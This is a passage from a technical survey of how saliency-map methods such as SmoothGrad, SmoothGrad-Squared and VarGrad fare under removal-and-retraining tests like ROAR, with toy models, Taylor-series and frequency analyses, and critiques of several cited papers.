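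SmoothGrad's poor result therefore needs a different interpretation. On Birdsnap, averaging raised accuracy from 57.51% to 64.64% when only the top tenth of pixels was kept, and from 56.08% to 65.02% when only the bottom tenth was kept. SmoothGrad is much better than the plain gradient by the first measure and much worse by the second. Both increases make sense if averaging put more informative pixels at both ends of the ranking. SmoothGrad's worse-than-random result may be due more to ranking pixels by signed value than to averaging.

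*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the sign issue and describes another way negative scores distort the test. Suppose cats and tigers both have stripes, and the network treats stripes as evidence for a tiger. Stripes then get positive scores in tiger pictures and negative scores in cat pictures. Removing the highest-scoring pixels deletes the stripes from the tigers but leaves them on the cats. In the altered images, on which the new network is trained, only cats have stripes. Cai and colleagues prove that in such cases the surviving feature carries more information about the class than it did before the removal.

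They also repeated the comparison on three smaller image collections. With 90% of the pixels removed, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than a random ranking, as in the original experiment. In an illustrated case with Integrated Gradients, accuracy was more than 20 points higher after keeping the top-ranked pixels than after removing them. When Cai and colleagues instead removed pixels by the magnitude of their scores, accuracy was 6 points lower than with the random ranking.

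Their main conclusion is that testers should keep the top pixels rather than remove them, the opposite of what Hooker and colleagues chose. They argue that removal requires a map to find every pixel that is informative about the class, including pixels the explained network never used, while keeping requires only that the pixels a map picks are useful. This is a good argument, and ranking by magnitude would not answer it, because an unused copy of the evidence has a score near zero and stays in the image whether or not pixels are ranked that way.

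Cai and colleagues' experimental support for the keeping tests is weaker. They expected, on theoretical grounds, that Integrated Gradients would do best, and they count its first place in every keeping test as evidence for those tests. But Integrated Gradients measures each pixel against a baseline value, and the tests delete pixels by setting them to that same value. This gives the method a built-in advantage, so its first place is little evidence that the tests are sound.

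The sign issue helps to explain why the methods that did worse than random did so. It has no bearing on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because squares and variances are never negative, so the drop to about 10% accuracy needs another explanation.

### Whether a new network can judge an explanation of the old one

A saliency map explains one network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of other networks trained later on different images. A reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues objected that the test therefore does not check whether a map is faithful to the network it explains.

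The reviewer's example was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with a patch added in a corner of each. In the training images, the shade of the patch reveals the digit, so a network can learn to use only the patch. A faithful map of that network highlights only the patch. If a tester deletes the patch and retrains, the new network learns to use the handwriting instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. A map that highlights both the patch and the handwriting gets a better score, even though the original network ignored the handwriting.

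This is close to the situation in which people most need saliency maps. A hospital would want to know if its network had been reading a label in the corner of a scan. ROAR would give a poor score to the map that revealed this if the scan itself also contained enough information for a diagnosis.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the test evaluates a different network from the one being explained, but they defend it by considering each possible outcome. If accuracy drops, especially by more than it does under a random ranking, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, either the original network did not use the deleted pixels, in which case the map's bad score is justified, or the same information remains elsewhere in the image.

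Accepting this defence means that a bad ROAR score cannot by itself show that a map is wrong, because the tester may not know whether the image contains copies of the deleted evidence. Decoy MNIST is an example. The defence also casts some doubt on the main result about single maps, since photographs contain a lot of duplication.

The claim that a drop in accuracy is good evidence is more useful, and it is the one that supports SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, but it can also fail. A mask that covers the whole object will make accuracy drop whether the original network used the whole object, one corner of it, or a patch of background that the mask includes. A program that found objects without consulting the network could therefore get an excellent score. The drop shows that the deleted pixels contained most of the information about the class, but we have to assume that the original network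 used that information.

The artificial data with 16 inputs shows how a model can rely on inputs that contain no information about the class. All 16 inputs shared a common source of noise, which was much stronger than the signal. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative inputs to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other 4. If it does, it relies heavily on those 12 inputs, and the fall in accuracy without retraining, which Hooker and colleagues treat as a false alarm, would correctly reflect that reliance. Retraining correctly showed which inputs contain information about the class, but not which inputs the original model relied on.

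Hooker and colleagues name one kind of model for which ROAR is unsuitable, the decision stump, which is a very small decision tree. A stump may use input A and ignore input D even when either would be enough. Deleting A then does not reduce accuracy after retraining, because the new stump uses D, and a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one. The remedy is to compute new maps after each round of retraining, so that D moves to the top of the ranking once A is gone. They could not do this at their scale, and they argue that deep networks do not need it because all inputs can contribute to a deep network's prediction. The Decoy MNIST network is a counterexample, at least in practice, because its design allows it to use the handwriting but it can classify the training images without doing so.

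Another reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues proposed training two identical networks from different random starting weights and comparing their maps, to check how well one network can substitute for another. If the maps agree, a retrained network is a more plausible substitute for the original, but if they disagree, the networks may use different pixels or the saliency method may be unreliable.

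The objection is much weaker if the tester retrains less of the network. Cai and colleagues freeze every layer of the explained network except the last, which they retrain on the altered images. With 10% of the training images and 10% of the usual passes through them, this takes about a hundredth of the time of full retraining. The frozen layers can't learn to extract evidence they didn't extract before. In the Decoy MNIST case, layers that respond only to the patch would provide little useful information once the patch was gone, so accuracy should fall and the faithful map should score well.

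The drawback is that most of the network has not been trained on images with deleted pixels, which is the problem retraining was meant to solve. On ImageNet the effect was modest for ResNet-50, which kept most of its accuracy with the pixels ranked highest by a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. On Swin, a transformer, plain Integrated Gradients did no better than random whether its top pixels were kept or removed, and smoothing restored its performance. Cai and colleagues attribute the recovery to the noise, which moves the method off a single straight path between the baseline and the image. They did not test SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, the two best methods in the original experiment, so it is unknown whether these would also do best in a test that leaves most of the explained network in place.

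## 2018 to 2026: why squared averages remove whole objects

In ROAR, squaring the noisy maps before averaging them turned a worse-than-random method into one of the best, and whole objects were missing from the altered photographs. Hooker and colleagues didn't explain either result. A simple model of random gradients reproduces most of the order of their results, but it assumes the most interesting part instead of explaining it.

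### A toy model of the ranking

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Suppose an object covers a fifth of an image. In each noisy copy, the gradient at every pixel is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation is 1 on the background and 2 on the object, and all the draws are independent.

If a background pixel has gradient b and an object pixel has gradient o, a signed map ranks the background pixel higher when b − o is positive. The distribution of b − o is symmetric around zero, so this happens half the time. Averaging 15 signed maps divides the standard deviations of b and o by √15, but the difference is still symmetric around zero, so the chance stays at 50%.

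With one squared map, the background pixel ranks higher if b² > o². Write b = z₁ and o = 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal. The condition becomes |z₂/z₁| < ½. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, which gives

P(b² > o²) = (2/π) × arctan(½) ≈ 0.295

With the mean of 15 squared maps, the background pixel's total is a sum of 15 squared standard normal variables, and the object pixel's total is four times another such sum. The background pixel ranks higher only if the first sum is more than four times the second. The ratio of the two sums has an F distribution with 15 and 15 degrees of freedom, and

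P(F > 4) ≈ 0.005

One squared gradient is a poor estimate of a pixel's spread. Its expected value is 4 on the object and 1 on the background, but a single draw on the object is often near zero. Averaging 15 squares reduces the typical error to about 37%, so the scores cluster around 1 and 4 with little overlap.

Squaring has to come before averaging. The mean of 15 signed gradients is still a normal variable with mean zero and twice the spread on the object as off it, so squaring it afterwards gives 30% again.

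The chance for a pair of pixels doesn't show which pixels survive a removal test. The last column of this table gives the object's share of the pixels that remain after deleting the top 90%:

| Ranking | Chance that a background pixel outranks an object pixel | Object's share of the remaining tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 20% |
| One signed map | 50% | 46% |
| Mean of 15 signed maps (SmoothGrad) | 50% | 46% |
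| One squared map | 30% | 11% |
| Mean of 15 signed maps, then squared | 30% | 11% |
| Mean of 15 squared maps (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| Variance of 15 maps (VarGrad) | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

A signed map can do worse than random even though each pairwise comparison is at chance, because it ranks the object's large negative gradients last. Deleting the top 90% therefore leaves more than twice as much of the object as random deletion does.

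The order closely matches the one in ROAR, where the signed gradient and SmoothGrad did worse than random, single squared maps did slightly better, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. The last two usually had similar scores.

SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient in ROAR, but the two tie in the model. Giving some object pixels a small non-zero mean would break the tie. Averaging preserves the mean and shrinks the random part, so it would push those pixels further towards the two ends of the ranking.

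### What the toy model assumes

This explanation depends mostly on the assumption that gradients vary more on the object than on the background. SmoothGrad-Squared finds the pixels whose gradients vary most, whatever those pixels show. If the gradients varied most on a background of leaves, the removal test would delete the leaves and keep the bird.

The model also gives every object pixel the same spread, so the object disappears as a whole. If the spread were large only around a dog's eyes and nose, the same arithmetic would delete the eyes and nose first. Because the model treats pixels as independent, it cannot represent spatial blur, which can raise a removal score by itself.

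The factor of 2 is arbitrary, and averaging squares can reveal even a small difference in spread, given enough copies. If the spread were only 20% larger on the object, a background pixel would outrank an object pixel 44% of the time with one squared map, about 25% of the time with the mean of 15, and less than 4% of the time with the mean of 100.

The copies also aren't fully independent, because they are all versions of one photograph. If the noise were so weak that every copy had the same gradient, 15 copies would do no better than one, and the chance would stay at 30%. If the 15 copies contained as much information as 5 independent ones, the chance would be about 8%.

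Some evidence supports a mean of zero. Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient. It would have been better to compare the square of the mean with the mean squared gradient, because a gradient and a squared gradient have different units.

The assumption about spread would be easy to check. One could take photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, compute the variance of the gradient at each pixel, and compare the variance inside and outside the outlines.

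### The averages as Taylor series

Seo and colleagues asked what the averages compute in terms of the network's derivatives. Their method is to expand the gradient around the original image. For a single pixel, let g be the gradient at the original image, and let g′, g″ and so on be its derivatives as the pixel's value changes. Then for noise ε,

g(x + ε) = g + g′ε + g″ε²/2 + g‴ε³/6 + …

Over many copies, ε and ε³ average to zero, ε² averages to σ², and ε⁴ averages to 3σ⁴. This gives

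SmoothGrad ≈ g + (σ²/2)g″ + (σ⁴/8)g⁗ + …

VarGrad ≈ σ²(g′)² + terms in σ⁴ and higher powers

SmoothGrad is the gradient plus higher derivatives. VarGrad contains only higher derivatives, because g is the same in every copy and a constant has no variance. (The published series for VarGrad appears to omit products such as g′g‴, which enter at order σ⁴ because ε and ε³ are correlated. This doesn't affect the conclusion.)

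Adding a linear function w·x to the class score shifts every gradient by w and leaves VarGrad unchanged, so in one sense Seo and colleagues are right to conclude that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. Their further claim that VarGrad has no relation to the saliency map is too strong. Doubling the class score doubles the gradient and quadruples VarGrad, so a network with large gradients will often have large variances.

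A linear model's higher derivatives are all zero, so its VarGrad map is zero everywhere. For the class score S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, SmoothGrad gives (3, −2), SmoothGrad-Squared gives (9, 4), and VarGrad gives (0, 0), even though x₁ and x₂ completely determine the score.

Now add the product of two more pixels, so that S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃x₄, and explain the point where x₃ and x₄ are both zero. The derivative with respect to x₃ is x₄, so in each copy it equals the noise in x₄. With σ = 0.5 the results are:

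| Pixel | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| x₂ | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

VarGrad ranks x₃ and x₄ first because the effect of each depends on the other. This holds more generally. For an image with many pixels, the leading term of VarGrad at pixel i is

σ² × Σⱼ (∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)²

Each term in the sum measures how much the gradient at pixel i changes when pixel j changes. When the noise is small, VarGrad therefore ranks pixels by how strongly their gradients depend on the values of all the pixels.

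That suggests why gradients might vary more on objects. To recognise a bird, a network has to combine many pixels of the bird, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others. The network may use the sky in a simpler way, or hardly at all. This is a guess. A network that recognises birds by the branches they sit on would presumably combine the branch pixels in the same way.

### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

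Seo and colleagues also conclude that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". They reason that if it did, the series would contain a smoothing term, but they find only the original gradient and higher derivatives.

This conflicts with the identity that, with unlimited copies, signed SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of S̄, the class score blurred by the noise:

∇S̄(x) = average of ∇S(x + ε)

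Sarpong and Commey state the identity in their 2026 taxonomy and note that it needs only mild conditions, such as a gradient that grows no faster than a polynomial.

The series and the identity agree because the higher-derivative terms in the series produce the smoothing. The term (σ²/2)g″ lowers the peaks of g, where the second derivative g″ is negative, and raises the troughs, where it is positive.

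This is easy to miss when looking at one term of the Taylor series at a time. Suppose the gradient fluctuates as a wave, g = sin(kx), with kσ = 2. Averaging over the noise multiplies the wave by e⁻², or about 0.14, which nearly flattens it. The Taylor series for this factor is 1 − 2 + 2 − 1.33 + 0.67 − …, with running totals of 1, −1, 1, −0.33 and 0.33. Stopping after three terms gives a factor of 1, which would mean that averaging changes nothing.

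The original argument for SmoothGrad was right that averaging smooths the gradient, in the sense that nearby images get more similar maps.

The identity fails when the gradients lose their signs. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values, which adds another ranking under the same name, and they point out that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. They don't discuss squares, but the same is true of them. Where a pixel's gradients cancel, the smoothed model is flat in that direction, but the averages of the absolute values and squares are still positive. Sarpong and Commey also describe VarGrad as an estimate of the smoothed model's gradient. This can't be right, because VarGrad is zero for a linear model even when the model's gradient is not.

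SmoothGrad-Squared therefore can't be defended as an explanation of a blurred version of the network. Changing one pixel by a small amount δ in each noisy copy changes the class score, and the mean square of that change is about δ² times the pixel's SmoothGrad-Squared score. That makes SmoothGrad-Squared a reasonable measure of sensitivity, but for noisy copies of the photograph rather than the photograph itself.

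### Why Taylor series fit ReLU networks poorly

The theorems in Seo and colleagues' paper require a class score with several continuous derivatives. In a ReLU network, all higher derivatives are zero inside each linear piece, and even the gradient is undefined at the border between two pieces.

The simplest case is a single ReLU, S(x) = max(0, x), at x = 0.1 with σ = 0.2. About 31% of the noisy copies fall below zero, where the gradient is 0, and the rest have a gradient of 1. SmoothGrad is therefore about 0.69, and VarGrad is 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.21. The Taylor series instead gives 1 for SmoothGrad and 0 for VarGrad, because the gradient at x = 0.1 is 1 and all its derivatives there are zero. The series uses only information from the piece containing the image, while all the variation comes from copies that cross to another piece. The blurred-model identity still holds, because it averages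 the slopes of whichever pieces the copies reach.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, but reply, citing theoretical work, that a neural network can approximate any smooth function. However, two functions can be close in value without having similar derivatives. For example, a polygon with a thousand sides is very close to a circle, but each side is straight.

No experiment settles how much this matters in practice. The paper explains that its series is intractable to compute because the number of higher derivatives grows so quickly with the number of pixels. It ends with a conjecture that higher derivatives are related to good explanations. The analysis shows what VarGrad leaves out but gives little reason to expect VarGrad to be faithful.

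### Gradients and noise as filters

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the same averages in terms of frequencies, which doesn't require a function to have many derivatives. When one pixel's value varies and the rest of the image stays fixed, the logarithm of the class probability traces a curve that can be written as a sum of sine waves. A high frequency means that the output rises and falls quickly as the pixel's value changes.

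Taking the gradient amplifies high frequencies. The derivative of sin(2πωx) is 2πω × cos(2πωx), so multiplying the frequency ω by ten makes the gradient ten times as large. Mehrpanah and colleagues offer this as another explanation for speckle, because small, rapid fluctuations in the output can dominate the gradient map.

Averaging over noise damps high frequencies. With Gaussian noise, the average of a wave shrinks by the factor e^(−2π²σ²ω²), which is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones. The combination multiplies each wave by

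ω × e^(−2π²σ²ω²), up to a constant

This product is a band-pass filter. It is small at both low and high frequencies and peaks at ω = 1/(2πσ). Doubling the noise level σ halves the peak frequency, so the choice of σ determines which of the network's fluctuations the map represents.

For SmoothGrad-Squared, Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a similar formula:

SmoothGrad-Squared ∝ ∫ ω² W(ω) e^(−8π²σ²ω²) dω

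W(ω) is the power, or squared amplitude, of the wave with frequency ω in the network's output. The factor ω² comes from the squared gradient, and the exponential comes from the noise.

There is a problem with this formula. The derivation in effect smooths the gradient and then squares it, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient first. For a single wave sin(2πωx), a direct calculation of the average squared gradient gives

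2π²ω² × [1 + cos(4πωx) × e^(−8π²σ²ω²)]

As the noise increases, the exponential term vanishes and the score approaches 2π²ω², but under the published formula it would fall to zero. Noise cancels the wave in a signed average because positive and negative slopes offset each other. Squared slopes are never negative, so they can't cancel. The filter account therefore holds for SmoothGrad, but only its claim that the gradient amplifies high frequencies is safe to keep for SmoothGrad-Squared.

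Mehrpanah and colleagues show SmoothGrad-Squared maps for ResNet-50 that become smoother as the noise increases, but the kind of damping in the formula may not be the cause. They also assume that the network responds linearly to the distribution of noisy images. They call this a strong assumption and link it to noise that stays close to the original image.

### The argument for squaring

Their case for squaring doesn't depend on the disputed formula. Suppose a pixel already has the value that suits the class best, so the score falls whether the pixel gets brighter or darker. The score might be S = −(x − x₀)², where x₀ is the pixel's value in the image. Half of the noisy copies have a positive gradient and half a negative one, so the signed average is zero even though the network is sensitive to the pixel. The mean squared gradient is 4σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

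Mehrpanah and colleagues say that symmetric noise keeps a signed average from capturing the even part of the function, the part that is the same on both sides of the image. They consider this a defect because an attribution should reflect the pixel's total contribution.

The sign of a pixel's score can also depend on the settings, and in some SmoothGrad maps it changes with the noise level. A score that changes continuously from positive to negative has to pass through zero, so at some noise level a pixel that the network uses gets a score of zero. Adding signed maps made with different settings can also cancel a pixel's positive and negative scores.

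These are good reasons to square if the aim is to find every pixel the network is sensitive to, but they don't explain why those pixels should form an object.

### How the noise level can reverse a ranking

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that two pixels can swap places in a SmoothGrad-Squared map when only σ changes. They give the two pixels equal total power but put all of it at a single frequency for each. According to their formula, a pixel with frequency ω then has the score ω²e^(−8π²σ²ω²). With frequencies of 1 and 2, the scores are:

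| Noise level σ | Pixel with frequency 1 | Pixel with frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The order changes when the noise reaches a σ of about 0.077, above which the damping outweighs the gradient's bias toward high frequencies.

The proof relies on the doubtful formula, so the example needs checking against the direct calculation. The ranking can still reverse, but in the other direction. Suppose the slower wave is at its steepest point and the faster wave is at a crest, where its slope is zero. Without noise, the slow pixel scores 4π² (about 39) and the fast one scores 0. With a lot of noise, their scores approach 2π² (about 20) and 8π² (about 79), so the fast pixel ranks first.

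So the warning holds even if the proof fails. Two people who apply SmoothGrad-Squared to the same network and photograph with different noise levels can delete different pixels as the "top 10%".

### Two ways to settle the noise level

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two remedies. One is a rule for choosing σ. It compares the shape of the filter with the spectrum of the network's output and picks the noise level at which they are most similar, by cosine similarity. For Gaussian noise this reduces to a simple recipe:

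1. Compute the SmoothGrad-Squared map at a range of noise levels.
2. Add up the scores in each map.
3. Multiply each total by σ^(5/2), which corrects for the filter's size.
4. Choose the σ with the largest result.

A user can apply the rule to a whole dataset, one image or even one pixel. The exponent 5/2 comes from the same formula for SmoothGrad-Squared, so it is no better justified than that formula. If the totals didn't fall as the noise increased, the rule would give the highest noise level available.

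Their other remedy, SpectralLens, computes SmoothGrad-Squared at many noise levels and averages the results, weighting all levels from zero to a maximum equally. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the noise level at which each pixel scores highest. SpectralLens is less arbitrary than a single hand-picked noise level, but the user still has to choose the maximum and the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues set the maximum where the uncertainty of the network's predictions stops rising normally as they add noise.

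They tested the methods on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by deleting single pixels, the highest-ranked first, without retraining. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. The two networks are ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, usual noise level | 0.157 | 0.209 |
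| SmoothGrad-Squared, noise chosen by the rule | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

The stated uncertainties are between 0.007 and 0.011. On ResNet-50, ordinary SmoothGrad-Squared with noise of 10% of the pixel range beat both remedies, and the version with the new rule did no better than signed SmoothGrad. On the transformer, both remedies clearly beat the ordinary version. The new rule also did better there on the reverse test, which starts from an altered image and restores the most important pixels first. It scored 0.412 against 0.375, where higher is better.

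Squaring itself helped only modestly. It improved SmoothGrad's deletion score by 0.022 on ResNet-50 and by 0.004 on the transformer, where the difference is within the error. Neither gain is close to the gap of almost 60 points in ROAR. The comparison may also be unfair to the signed maps, because Mehrpanah and colleagues reversed all the maps' signs before ranking the pixels. They did this because their formula for the average gradient has a minus sign, but the formula already equals the gradient, so no reversal is needed.

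They present these scores as a check on their theory, not as a ranking of methods, and they mainly claim that the remedies give consistent results. Fixing the noise level by a rule ensures that two users get the same map, but it doesn't make the map more faithful.

### Pixel frequencies are not image frequencies

In this analysis, "high frequency" refers to the network's response as a single pixel changes. In image processing, the term usually refers to fine detail across an image, such as fur or grass. A pixel in a clear blue sky would still count as high-frequency here if small changes in its brightness made the output rise and fall. Mehrpanah and colleagues find that fine detail in the image often coincides with high frequencies in the network's response, though their evidence is a set of example pictures. They also warn against comparing the frequencies of different images.

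Each pixel has its own curve and frequencies, and nothing in the formulas connects a pixel to its neighbours. The analysis could therefore explain why a pixel scores highly, but not why the high-scoring pixels lie side by side in the shape of a whole object, such as a bird.

The structure of the network may explain why squared averages remove whole objects. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, a unit in a deeper layer receives input from a whole patch of the image. When noise switches that unit on or off, the gradient can change at every pixel in the patch, rising at some and falling at others. A signed average tends to cancel these changes, while a squared average adds them up and so raises the score of every pixel in the patch. Patches that overlap on an object would then raise the score of the whole object.

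## 2019 to 2026: how the averages fared in other removal tests

Hooker and colleagues based their case for squared averages on one network design, ResNet-50, and one way of deleting pixels. Researchers have since changed the network, the images, the filler and the scoring rule, and have not found the 2019 ranking in every test. In a 2022 test that hid the deleted area, plain SmoothGrad ranked first and both squared averages ranked below an unaveraged map, at least with Integrated Gradients as the base estimator.

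### ROAR on small images

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) ran the test closest to the original in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. They used ROAR on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in 100 classes, and retrained a nine-layer convolutional network three times for each setting. They compared their own method, FullGrad, with SmoothGrad-Squared because the latter had done so well in the original experiment. FullGrad lowered accuracy more than SmoothGrad-Squared, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, a coarse map computed from a late layer of the network. They reported the result as a curve, without giving numbers for the gaps.

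FullGrad starts from an identity that holds exactly for ReLU networks:

f(x) = x·∂f/∂x + b·∂f/∂b

Here b contains the biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. The identity splits the class score into a part for the pixels and a part for the neurons. In a convolutional network, the neurons' part forms a small map for every channel of every layer. FullGrad takes the absolute value of each map, rescales it and enlarges it to the size of the image, then adds all the maps together.

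FullGrad therefore resembles SmoothGrad-Squared in removing the signs of many maps before adding them, although FullGrad's maps come from different neurons and involve no noise. When Srinivas and Fleuret kept the signs, FullGrad did worse on ROAR but better on a task in which the tester turns a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels. That task depends on which pixels count for the 8 and which count against it. So removing signs before adding seems to help with ROAR in particular, and I'd hesitate to call it a general improvement.

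They also ran a test without retraining, on ImageNet photographs and a network called VGG-16. They blackened the *least* important pixels first and measured how much the output for the top class changed, where a smaller change was better. They chose this order because blackening the most important pixels gave about the same result for several methods as blackening random ones. FullGrad again scored best. This test included plain SmoothGrad but not SmoothGrad-Squared, and their ROAR test included SmoothGrad-Squared but not plain SmoothGrad, so neither test compares the two averages directly.

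### Adding the two retraining scores together

Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019), in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, combined KAR and ROAR into one number. They added up the accuracies at five rates for each test, as fractions, and subtracted the ROAR total from the KAR total. A random ranking scores zero, and higher is better. These are their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | KAR total | ROAR total | Combined score |
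|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.04 |
| Guided Backprop | 3.60 | 3.57 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.62 | 3.58 | 0.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 3.52 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of Guided Backprop | 3.49 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of Integrated Gradients | 3.56 | 2.68 | 0.88 |
| SMOE Scale | 3.61 | 2.31 | 1.30 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.64 | 2.27 | 1.37 |
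| SMOE Scale times Grad-CAM++ | 3.66 | 2.22 | 1.44 |

Mundhenk and colleagues copied the accuracies in the first six rows from Hooker and colleagues, so those rows are not new evidence for the squared averages. Squared averaging made the KAR total slightly worse for all three base estimators, and the whole gain in the combined score came from ROAR. KAR totals in the table differ by at most 0.17 and ROAR totals by up to 1.46, so differences in the combined score come mostly from ROAR.

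The last three rows are new. SMOE Scale, their own method, computes no gradient. It uses only a forward pass to measure how strongly and how unevenly the neurons respond at each place in five layers. It isn't specific to a class, yet it scores nearly as well as the best squared average. They weighted the five layers using results from an earlier retraining test, which may have helped, but equal weights still gave 1.15.

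Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, can only mark broad regions, because on ResNet-50 its map is a grid of about 7 by 7 cells stretched over the photograph. Two reviewers of Hooker and colleagues' paper had asked how such coarse maps would do, and Grad-CAM++ did very well. With the top 90% of pixels removed, where lower is better, accuracy was 14.92% for Grad-CAM++ and 11.09% for SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient. With only the top 10% kept, where higher is better, Grad-CAM++ led 66.75% to 63.25%. Mundhenk and colleagues trained their own networks for the new methods, so a gap of a point or two may mean little. But a squared average of 15 gradient maps clearly has no great advantage over a blurry map that needs no noisy copies.

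### Infidelity: predicting how the score will change

The retraining tests use only the order of the pixels. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses the scores themselves. It treats a map as a set of predictions about the network's output:

INFD = average over I of [I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the drop in class score predicted from a map and the actual drop, so lower is better. The tester subtracts a change I from the image x and doesn't retrain the network. If Φ is the map and f is the class score, the predicted drop is I·Φ and the actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I). For example, if the predicted drop from covering a patch is 3 and the actual drop is 5, the squared error is 4.

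The three averages score very differently on this measure than on ROAR. For the earlier linear score S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, let I change both pixels by independent random amounts with mean zero and variance 1. SmoothGrad gives (3, −2), which predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. VarGrad gives (0, 0), which predicts no change, so its infidelity is 13. SmoothGrad-Squared gives (9, 4), which has the wrong sign for x₂ and the wrong scale for both pixels, so its infidelity is 72. Even when that map is scaled down to minimize its infidelity, the result is 9.3.

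Yeh and colleagues tested only signed SmoothGrad. They wanted to know whether averaging could make a map more stable without making it less accurate. Their measure of instability, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map when the image moves by at most a distance r:

SENS = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Low sensitivity is useless as a goal by itself, because a map that is the same for every image has a perfect score of zero. Averaging reduces sensitivity in the sense that the averaged map's sensitivity can be no larger than the average sensitivity of the maps around x, because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences, and some of those cancel.

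The argument about infidelity also depends on cancellation. Suppose two noisy copies of an image produce maps whose predictions for the original image are wrong by +3 and −1. The averaged map is wrong by +1, so its squared error is 1, while the average squared error of the two maps is 5. Yeh and colleagues call the ratio of these two errors C₂, which is 0.2 here and can't exceed 1.

There is a complication, because each copy's map explains that copy, and the network may respond differently to the same deletion in the copy and in the original. The constant C₁ measures this mismatch. It is the mean squared difference between the two responses, divided by the mean squared error of the copies' maps. If the mismatch in the example is 0.2, C₁ is 0.2/5, or 0.04. Both constants are defined for the worst image. The theorem then states that

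INFD of the averaged map ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average INFD of the copies' maps

With these numbers, the averaged map's infidelity is at most a third of the copies' average. Yeh and colleagues give the condition as C₁ ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71, but that is too loose, because the bound's denominator is zero at C₁ = ¼. Above ¼ the bound is negative, and infidelity can't be negative because it is an average of squares. C₁ therefore has to be below ¼, and an improvement is guaranteed only if C₂ is also smaller than 1 − 2√C₁.

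The guarantee therefore applies when the network responds to deletions in nearly the same way across all the copies, but the copies' maps vary a lot. This matches the usual explanation of speckle, in which the score stays steady while the gradient changes sharply. It also suggests a limit on the noise, because the network responds differently to deletions in heavily altered copies, which increases C₁.

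The theorem holds for any kind of map, including squared gradients. It gives conditions under which SmoothGrad-Squared has lower infidelity than single squared maps, but it doesn't give a reason to square the gradients.

The table shows infidelity before and after SmoothGrad, measured by deleting square patches. The gains were uneven. Yeh and colleagues removed patches because deleting scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. They multiplied each map by the image's difference from a baseline before scoring it. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is like CIFAR-100 but with ten classes.

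| Map | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 → 1.89 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 → 1.72 | 16.03 → 15.90 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Guided Backprop | 2.38 → 1.88 | 15.99 → 13.93 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| Map built to minimise infidelity | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

SmoothGrad improved both measures in almost every case, though Yeh and colleagues say it did so in all of them. Guided Backprop's infidelity on ImageNet and the gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 stayed the same. The best result was on MNIST with noisy baselines instead of patches, where the gradient's infidelity fell from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, averaging roughly halved the sensitivity of all three maps but hardly changed their infidelity, so the maps became much steadier without predicting the network's behaviour much better.

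The last row is the map with the lowest infidelity, which shows how much room for improvement there was. It can be found by least squares, as if fitting a line to the changes in the score. This map is also an average of Integrated Gradients maps computed over many deletions, with weights that depend on the deletion. A more accurate map can be less stable. On ImageNet, this one had a sensitivity of 1.33, compared with 1.16 for the plain gradient.

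Yeh and colleagues also tested whether maps with lower infidelity help people. In a small study with planted captions, 16 people looked at maps and guessed which half of the image the network used. They were right 88% of the time with the map built to minimise infidelity, whose infidelity was 0.00. Averaging the gradient lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's success rose only from 47% to 50%, which is chance.

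### How the shape of a mask gives away the class

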